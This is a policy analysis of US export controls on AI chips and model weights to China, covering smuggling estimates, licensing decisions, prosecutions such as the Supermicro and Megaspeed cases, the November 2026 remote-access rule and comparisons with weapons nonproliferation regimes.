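The unit undervalues the H20 because it measures only calculations per second. The H20 also moves data in and out of memory very quickly and, according to ChinaTalk, may be better than an H100 at running trained models.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement to the H20, but it reversed course in July. China then restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Under a January 2026 rule, the Department decides each application separately and the US government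 takes a 25 per cent cut.

The Department approved sales of 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had sought, according to a congressional committee. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* also reports that none had arrived by May and very few by July. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants despite Pentagon* reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s to China in the three months to October before halting shipments. At about $25,000 a chip, that would be fewer than 100,000 chips.

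The rules for other countries were looser. The Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the requirement. Companies in Singapore and Malaysia could therefore keep buying advanced chips without a licence until November 2026. A new rule then required licences for chip sales to five countries, and restricted sales to foreign data centres that rent much of their capacity to Chinese firms.

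The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the chip controls along with other American export controls, including those on Russia. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts BIS's budget at $191 million in June 2025, of which about $55 million was for enforcement. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, although BIS had gained many new duties in 2022. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million. For comparison, the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit.

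### From 282,000 alleged to 660,000 estimated

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The 90 per cent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two models, one of chips leaving the legal supply chain and one of sales inside China.

The first model starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025. Epoch lists twelve cases, involving about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e.

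| Alleged source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Servers made by Supermicro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | About 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | About 27,000 | About 30,000 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the total therefore comes from two unproven allegations. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, but the only servers they explicitly say reached China were worth $510 million. The Megaspeed figure comes from a difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage or in another data centre.

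To allow for this doubt, Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers were diverted to China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then reduces the total by about a fifth for inaccurate reporting. One case with a guilty plea suggests a large discount is sensible. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, the Texas company Hao Global admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea deal indicates reached China. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $44 million, a little over a quarter of the $160 million.

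The next step accounts for undiscovered smuggling and affects the answer more than anything else. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25 per cent of diverted computing power. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It reasons that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments.

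A simplified version of the model shows how much the total depends on the detection rate. Taking the middle of Epoch's range for each of the two big cases gives about 190,000 H100e, and the discount for inaccurate reporting reduces this to about 150,000. Dividing that by the detection rate gives the total.

| Assumed share detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
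| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch's full simulation draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input. It gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone can produce almost that entire range. Epoch puts the upper bound for this rate at 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a footnote. The choice hardly affects the median, but in the simplified version it moves the low end by about 60,000 H100e.

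The figure of 25 per cent could be too low, because very large orders attract attention and investigators may have found most of the volume even if they have missed most of the smugglers. It could also be too high, because a Chinese company that arranges its own imports through a shell company never has to advertise, so journalists have little chance of noticing it. Nobody has yet measured the rate for AI chips.

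### Counting sellers inside China

Epoch's second model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found sellers fairly easily, because selling these chips isn't illegal in China and sellers want customers to find them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. Epoch assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, with a wider range for 2025, and that each usually sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

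If 75 sellers each sold 1,500 chips a year, they would sell 112,500 in total. Epoch thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the year's total would be about 137,000. The full model covers two years and includes much larger sellers during the H20 ban, when one company reportedly moved almost $400 million worth of chips. It also weights newer chips by their higher computing power, with an Nvidia B200 equal to about 2.5 H100s. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

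Epoch then averages random results from the two models, with more weight on the first. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the second model's 700,000 than to the first's 530,000, because averaging estimates with a small chance of very high values can raise the median. For example, if two models each gave 300, 500 or 1,200 with equal probability, both would have a median of 500, but the median of their average would be 750.

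Averaging the two models also narrows the range, perhaps too much. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either model's. That would be reasonable if the models' errors were unrelated, but five of the smuggling cases appear in Epoch's evidence for both, and much of the evidence for each comes from newspaper reports. Epoch also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which seems too strong when both models' ranges include lower totals and two open cases dominate the evidence.

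### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade gap

CNAS and ChinaTalk arrived at lower figures, though their ranges overlap heavily with Epoch's.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips (about 20,000 to 800,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e, taken from CNAS | 312,000 H100e (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
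| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 H100e (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest chips in 2025. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's model of Chinese sellers uses the CNAS method and some of its ranges.

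ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public. The increase may be right, but exposing a case moves chips from the undiscovered part of the total to the discovered part without changing the total that reached China. If a modeller keeps the detection rate at 25 per cent, each newly discovered chip adds four to the estimate, although the discovery is also a reason to raise the rate.

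A larger allegation from late 2026 has the same problem. The news site The Information reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That is more than the total in Epoch's twelve cases. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify the allegation. The report links Megaspeed to the network, so some of these chips may already be in Epoch's count.

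Trade statistics are more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because an exporter evading American law has reason to hide the destination, while the Chinese importer has much less to fear from declaring the goods honestly. At the Supermicro price of roughly $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100e.

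The gap is evidence of smuggling on the scale of the big cases, but it doesn't add 180,000 to the total, because some of these servers may be the ones in the Supermicro or Megaspeed allegations. Customs services also record re-exports and values differently, and not every server contains AI chips. So we can't tell from the gap whether the total is nearer 300,000 or a million.

Investigators have traced far fewer chips individually. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases and 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million in Asian trade data. It searched only for records that named the chips and believes the true volume is much larger.

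In a clearer case, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed in November 2026 that it had delivered a server rack now in Shanghai, with 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, to a Malaysian customer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had obtained the export permits and a signed promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations. The rack's serial numbers showed where it had gone, but only after it was in China.

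### Do the controls leak badly, or do they still bind?

Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips is roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. That implies a world total of about 22 million H100e (660,000 divided by 0.03) and a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 9 per cent of the world's. Subtracting the smuggled chips leaves about 1.3 million H100e that China bought legally or made itself. The next table adds Epoch's low, middle and high estimates of smuggled chips to that figure.

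| Smuggled (H100e) | China's total | Smuggled share of China's total | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.6 million | 18% | 7% |
| 660,000 | 2.0 million | 33% | 9% |
| 1.6 million | 2.9 million | 55% | 13% |

ChinaTalk's separate count is similar, at about 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Chinese firms could also rent about 1 million H100e in other countries, which the controls largely allowed at the time. In Epoch's tracker of chip imports, China accounts for about 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022, and the United States for 72 per cent.

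On the middle estimate, smuggling increased China's stock by half. The smuggled chips also matter more than an equal number of legal ones. About half of those that Epoch thinks arrived in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, whereas the legal ones were mostly versions that Nvidia had weakened to meet the rules. Tightening the rules may also have increased smuggling. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of chips in China during the three months of the H20 ban, although Blackwells were also becoming widely available then.

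But even the high estimate puts China's share of the world's computing power at 13 per cent. Judging how much the controls withheld requires knowing what Chinese companies would have bought without them. If they would have held 20 per cent of the world's stock, or 4.4 million H100e, the controls kept out more than half of that amount, but if they would have held 10 per cent, the controls kept out almost nothing.

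The licence applications suggest that demand was well above supply. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China in six months. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so this was considerably more computing power than all of China had at the end of 2025. Alibaba alone sought about 950,000 chips and received permission for 75,000. Buyers who expect a partial refusal may ask for more than they need, but demand would still exceed supply unless they were exaggerating a great deal.

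Prices also suggest that the controls bind. Epoch notes that smuggled servers may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and in one case servers that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million. At those prices, a Chinese developer with a fixed budget can buy only half to two-thirds as much computing power. However, CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. That may reflect a surplus of older chips at the time rather than easy access to the newest ones.

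The shortage is probably worse for training new models than for running existing ones. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates computing power from the work that Chinese systems do. It suggests that China may have plenty for chatbots and other everyday uses but too few of the best chips to train new models quickly. Its total of 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips, matches ChinaTalk's first count almost exactly. But it assumes that only 20 per cent of the chips are working at any moment, which would mean that China isn't simply short of chips. Assuming 10 or 30 per cent instead would give 5.6 million or 1.9 million, so the match is only weak confirmation of the first count.

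The controls are less effective at keeping chips away from particular users. Reuters found that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*. The university is a military research centre that has been on the US trade blacklist since 2001. It had also signed five contracts to rent computing power from Chinese companies. Two chips add almost nothing to the national total, but they might be enough for a small research project.

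US licensing decisions could change China's supply more than smuggling has. If all 879,000 licensed chips had arrived, they would have added more computing power than Epoch's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chip production?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the restrictions help his Chinese competitors. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another local firm, which then has more money and experience to improve its chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have supplied about 904,000 H100 equivalents, half the computing power inside the country. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that supply.

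Some recent events fit the argument. In September 2026 Huawei said its next AI chip would be ready nine months ahead of schedule, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips (The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*). That choice would have been unusual in 2024. CNAS counted 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China and whose training hardware was known, and only two were trained on Chinese chips.

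Beijing's policy makes it hard to tell how much of this growth the controls caused. China restricted the H20 after Washington allowed its export again, and it generally discourages purchases of American AI chips, though Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that Beijing made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. The American controls may have persuaded Chinese officials that foreign supply was unreliable, but those officials might have protected a local industry anyway, just as North Korea might have sought self-reliance without sanctions. A comparison with chips that the United States never restricted, such as ordinary laptop processors, would help separate the two causes. If Chinese buyers switched to domestic versions of those just as fast, industrial policy would explain more of the change than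 the controls do.

Chinese demand helps Huawei only if it can make enough chips, and the United States also restricts the equipment for making them. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and only around 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips. It estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Some of Huawei's supply also came from abroad. CNAS's count includes chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose role American authorities were investigating in 2025.

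The controls on finished chips have probably sped up Chinese production somewhat, by giving Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. But through 2026, the extra output has been small compared with what Nvidia could have supplied.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. The Commerce and Justice departments gave those numbers in a joint statement, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. Commerce also claimed that penalties in export control cases had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. That figure covers all controlled exports, and one or two very large settlements could account for most of the rise.

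The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder and two others with conspiring to send servers to Chinese customers through a company in Southeast Asia. The co-founder pleaded not guilty and has left the company. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*. In October prosecutors charged the owner of another supplier, Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. Both cases remain allegations, unlike the case against Hao Global, whose founder also pleaded guilty.

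Penalties could in theory make smuggling unprofitable. The dealer who bought servers for about $50 million and sold them for $103 million made roughly $53 million before other costs. CNAS thinks that several of the cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million. With a 25 per cent chance of paying $200 million, the expected fine is $50 million, about the same as the dealer's profit, and smugglers also risk prison. But the actual chance of punishment must be lower than 25 per cent, because Epoch's detection rate includes cases that only journalists have uncovered, and American courts can't easily reach a seller in Shenzhen.

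The Megaspeed case shows how long the US can take to penalize a company it suspects. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, American agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Commerce did not put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist until late November 2026, seventeen months after the check. By early December, prosecutors had charged no one at the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

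By then Congress was questioning Nvidia about its dealings with the company. Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December he told a Senate committee that he now believed it was happening. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers and often doesn't deal directly with the final buyer.

Cooperation abroad has been uneven. Singapore's authorities said they received little information or help from the United States when they looked into Megaspeed in 2025. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that Megaspeed's local subsidiary was not under investigation, because his government had seen no credible evidence and received no formal request. Three days later his ministry said it was checking whether any chips had left the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against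 chip smuggling as local AI sector*.

Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025. Customs officers have used the rule in at least five linked seizures worth over RM100 million (about $24 million) in total, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. That is less than 1 per cent of the gap in the trade figures for 2024 and 2025. A deputy minister told parliament in November 2026 that data centres in Malaysia must follow the new American rules. The government acted under American pressure.

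Singapore has gone less far. It has charged four people and four companies with fraud for allegedly telling server suppliers that firms in Singapore would be the final users. The government says it will prosecute breaches of Singapore's own laws but does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A trader who re-exports a server from Singapore without deceiving anyone may therefore have broken only American law.

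## Can export controls reach model weights and rented computing power?

A smuggled server has to cross a border, where customs officers can inspect it, and its serial numbers can show where it went. Model weights and rented computing power can reach users abroad without any goods being shipped. Model weights are numbers in a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in a little over two hours. The sender still has the original, so nothing goes missing. With rented computing power, the chip stays in the data centre that lawfully bought it, and a customer in another country sends it work over a network.

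The United States has written export controls on both model weights and rented computing power. It never enforced the control on weights, and the control on rented computing power took effect in November 2026. Both are American law, so other governments have no duty under the UN Charter to help enforce them.

### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It included a worldwide licence requirement for chips and a new control on model weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the weights control covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. If each H100 chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 20,000 of them would take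 nearly five months to reach that threshold.

A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, unless an exception applied. BIS would normally approve licences for 18 places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refuse them for everywhere else. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls. A company in Riyadh that trained a large enough model on Nvidia's best chips, for example, would have needed American permission to send the weights to Cairo.

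The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer therefore needed a licence to send a closed model to a data centre in Brazil but could publish the same weights worldwide without one. The exemption is understandable because the rule was partly a security standard, and such a standard makes sense only for weights that the developer wants to keep secret. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) describes one aim of the rule as keeping weights stored abroad under strict security.

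The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, the week companies had to start complying with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with the many countries it put in a lower tier. These complaints were mostly about limits on chips, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of whether the weights control would have worked.

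BIS has not replaced the old control on model weights, which the rule of November 2026 formally deleted, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). What remains works more like a catch-all control. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a warning from May 2025 that a foreign company could end up on the US trade blacklist for training a model for a Chinese firm, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the new rule on rented chips, Holland & Knight reports, BIS will also treat a data centre as serving a Chinese company if the centre's customer trains models for that company or provides models to it. A Singaporean start-up therefore can't avoid the rule by renting the chips itself and selling Alibaba the finished model. But the rule applies only because the start-up rents the chips,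 and no separate control covers the model file.

### Publication, theft and distillation

Open models limit how much a control on weights can achieve. If a control kept the best closed model away from a Chinese laboratory completely, but an equally good open model appeared three months later, the control would have delayed the laboratory by three months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2024, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. Both estimates compare released models on tests, so they miss models that developers have built but not yet released, and the gap may well have changed since. Several of the strongest open models also come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and an American licence rule can't withhold those from China.

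A licence requirement alone does little to prevent theft, because a spy who copies a company's files is already committing a crime. Security matters more, and the storage conditions in the 2025 rule might have improved it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but somebody posted them publicly within about two weeks. Anyone can copy a leaked model, whereas each smuggled server adds only one server to China's supply. People who download the model still need chips to run it, so controls on chips limit how widely they can use it.

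Distillation lets a developer imitate a strong model without using its weights. The developer sends the model a large number of questions through its ordinary paid service, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. This is often legitimate. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 model to improve several smaller models, and published the results. But in February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

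That is about 670 exchanges per account, which for many accounts would look like ordinary heavy use. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much their models improved. A distilled model usually gains only some of the original's abilities, and its developer still needs a decent model to start from. Even so, no rule on exporting weights would have applied, because only text left the company. Developers can make distillation harder by verifying customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts, but these are company security measures unless a government orders them.

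### How Chinese companies could rent what they couldn't buy

Since October 2023, American rules have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips are "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules left unclear whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company if that company only rented it from a Malaysian owner. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

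National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. In a letter of 15 November 2026, reported by MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms could rent about 1 million H100e abroad, which is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips. If both estimates are about right, lawful rental had become a bigger gap in the controls than smuggling.

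BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its stated purpose, according to BIS (2026), is to stop companies from getting around the shipping restrictions through data centres in third countries. (The press release refers to "super intelligence" chips, the Trump administration's term for AI chips.)

The rule controls the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places.

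The limit is 12 million in total processing performance, or TPP. This is a measure of a chip's speed that also takes account of how precise its calculations are:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × number of bits in each calculation

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips that the covered companies can use at a data centre. The total exceeds 12 million at 758 H100s.

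Under a separate test, based on its reading of the 2023 rule, BIS now treats a chip as "for" a Chinese company if that company is the data centre's main remote user, with more than half of its computing power. The table applies both tests to hypothetical data centres with H100s.

| Data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | TPP rented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 700 | 11.1 million | Passes both tests |
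| 10,000 chips | 800 | 12.7 million | Over the limit; new chips need a licence |
| Two linked sites of 5,000 chips | 400 at each | 12.7 million | Over the limit, because linked sites count together |
| 1,000 chips | 600 | 9.5 million | Under the limit, but the company uses more than half |

BIS decides licence applications case by case. The only systems exempt from the 12 million limit are those that just rank or recommend products and content, as shopping and social media sites do. The supplier must report these systems.

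The limit is low compared with the largest training runs. At the speed assumed earlier, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old weights rule. But they could train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A company with 757 H100s could repeat that run in about five months.

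A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. Replacing the 1 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate would take more than 1,300 such rentals, and the sites would probably count as linked data centres under the rule if a customer joined them for one training run.

### Who has to check, and who is exempt

According to National Law Review, BIS expects a chip exporter to obtain a data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, so the exporter can't safely ship. This American rule is stricter than the catch-all clause for North Korea in Resolution 2270, which had no effect until an official became suspicious.

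The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre that once served only Indonesian banks starts renting 800 H100s to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for entities that the American government has approved.

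Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. WilmerHale points out that American companies are still subject to the limit on renting to Chinese customers. The five-country requirement may move business to American cloud companies, which BIS can watch and punish more easily.

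The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because nobody has exported their chips, according to National Law Review. A Chinese firm may therefore still be able to rent computing power in Texas that a Malaysian data centre would now need a licence to provide. American authorities could at least inspect the Texan operator's records directly.

### First reactions

Lawyers quickly questioned whether BIS has the power to do all this. Its governing statute covers exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend that power to cloud computing, the Remote Access Security Act, which hasn't become law. BIS can reply that it is regulating transfers of chips, not the rental service. That argument looks strongest for new shipments and weakest for chips a foreign company already owns.

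BIS has drawn more criticism for claiming that the 2023 rule always covered data centres whose main user was a Chinese company. It also tells those who broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about earlier rentals "contestable", and National Law Review objects that BIS is applying the prohibition retroactively. A company that relied on BIS's old advice about cloud services would have a good argument in court, but it might still settle rather than lose its supply of chips.

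The immediate problem for data centre operators is finding out who uses their chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to learn who their customers' customers are. Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures would help to check how many chips a site has, but not who uses them. The same article reports that countries that tolerate evasion face the threat of import restrictions and blacklistings under the rule.

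A front company can lie to a data centre operator as easily as to a machine tool manufacturer, but rented computing power is easier to take back than shipped hardware. If investigators trace the company to Beijing after six months, the operator can close its account the same day, whereas a server already in Shanghai would be out of the investigators' reach.

### Earlier rules on designs, software and training

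Non-proliferation law has had the same difficulty for decades with intangible technology transfers, which include emailed designs, software downloads and the training of specialists. States have been slow to control these transfers. In 2006, the 1540 Committee found that fewer than half of the states with export controls reported any on intangible transfers.

The Security Council has also restricted teaching. Resolution 1737 "calls upon" states to prevent specialised training of Iranians in subjects that could help the nuclear programme. Resolution 2270 "decides" that states shall prevent such training of North Koreans, and names subjects such as nuclear engineering and advanced computer simulation. A university can apply a rule about nationality fairly easily, but it is much harder to know what difference the rule made, because a student who was turned away may have learned the same material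 from published papers.

American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, after he gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to research for a military drone. The conviction shows that prosecutors can enforce such rules when a military contract specifies who may see the work, but it doesn't show how many similar transfers went unnoticed.

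Encryption software is the closest comparison with model weights. Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption programs as munitions. Phil Zimmermann released one, PGP, for free in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges, and in 2000 the government dropped most of its restrictions on such software. But for years American companies had obeyed the controls, selling foreigners browsers with deliberately weakened encryption, because they had export business to lose. A control on weights would probably work in a similar way, with large closed developers obeying it and anyone willing to publish weights making it less relevant.

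A design is also not enough on its own. The Khan network's customers had centrifuge drawings but still needed thousands of precisely made parts, and governments caught some of them trying to get those parts. Model weights are more complete than a drawing because they run as soon as somebody loads them onto suitable chips, but the chips are physical goods that governments can still control.

### Could governments restrict research methods too?

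Even if a government controlled every chip and every set of weights, researchers could find ways to train better models with less computing power. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore considers how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. The paper builds on a 2025 draft agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agreement would restrict both chips and research, which goes well beyond any current export control.

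Much of this research is hard to control because it needs so little equipment. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s provide about 1 per cent of the limit in the November 2026 rule. Scher knows of no way to find every group of eight chips in the world.

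A ban might still have some effect for two reasons. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, and larger clusters are easier to find. Also, few people can advance the most capable models, probably tens of thousands at most. Scher lists 28 possible measures, though some are not ready for use and some may be undesirable. They include rewards for whistleblowers, review of papers before publication, inspectors at AI companies and software that searches a company's code for forbidden research.

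Several of these have precedents, though not all are encouraging. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none ever has. A government that suspected a secret AI project would probably also hesitate to accuse another government without strong evidence.

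Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort devoted to frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, and describes the figure as speculative. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. The estimate assumes that humans will keep doing the research. If AI systems come to do most of it, a secret project could easily copy them and would need only the chips to run them.

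## Which findings carry over from weapons technology to AI?

An embargo on centrifuge parts and an export control on AI chips are both meant to deny a country equipment it can't easily make. But chips go out of date much faster than centrifuges, and China is a far richer target than North Korea or Libya. The United States also imposed the chip controls under its own law, without a Security Council order. Some findings from the weapons cases therefore apply to AI unchanged, while others apply only to certain countries or need changing.

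### Four technologies compared

The missile column in this table rests mainly on the Iraqi and North Korean cases, and several entries are rough judgements.

| Condition | Centrifuge parts | Missile components | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Few for advanced machines, many for basic ones | Few for engines and fuel mixers, many for electronics | One dominant designer and one dominant manufacturer | Few for the best closed models; anyone with a copy for open ones |
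| Detection | Hard, even once a plant is running | Launches are visible, parts are not | Hard in a crate, easier in a large data centre | Very hard |
| Civilian use | High for materials, low for finished rotors | High for electronics, low for guidance systems | Very high | Very high |
| Goes out of date | Over decades | Over years or decades | Within a few years | Within months or a few years |
| Is one success enough? | Nearly, once a plant is large enough | No, unless the target learns to make the part | Not for a rival; perhaps for a small group | Yes, because anyone can copy the file |
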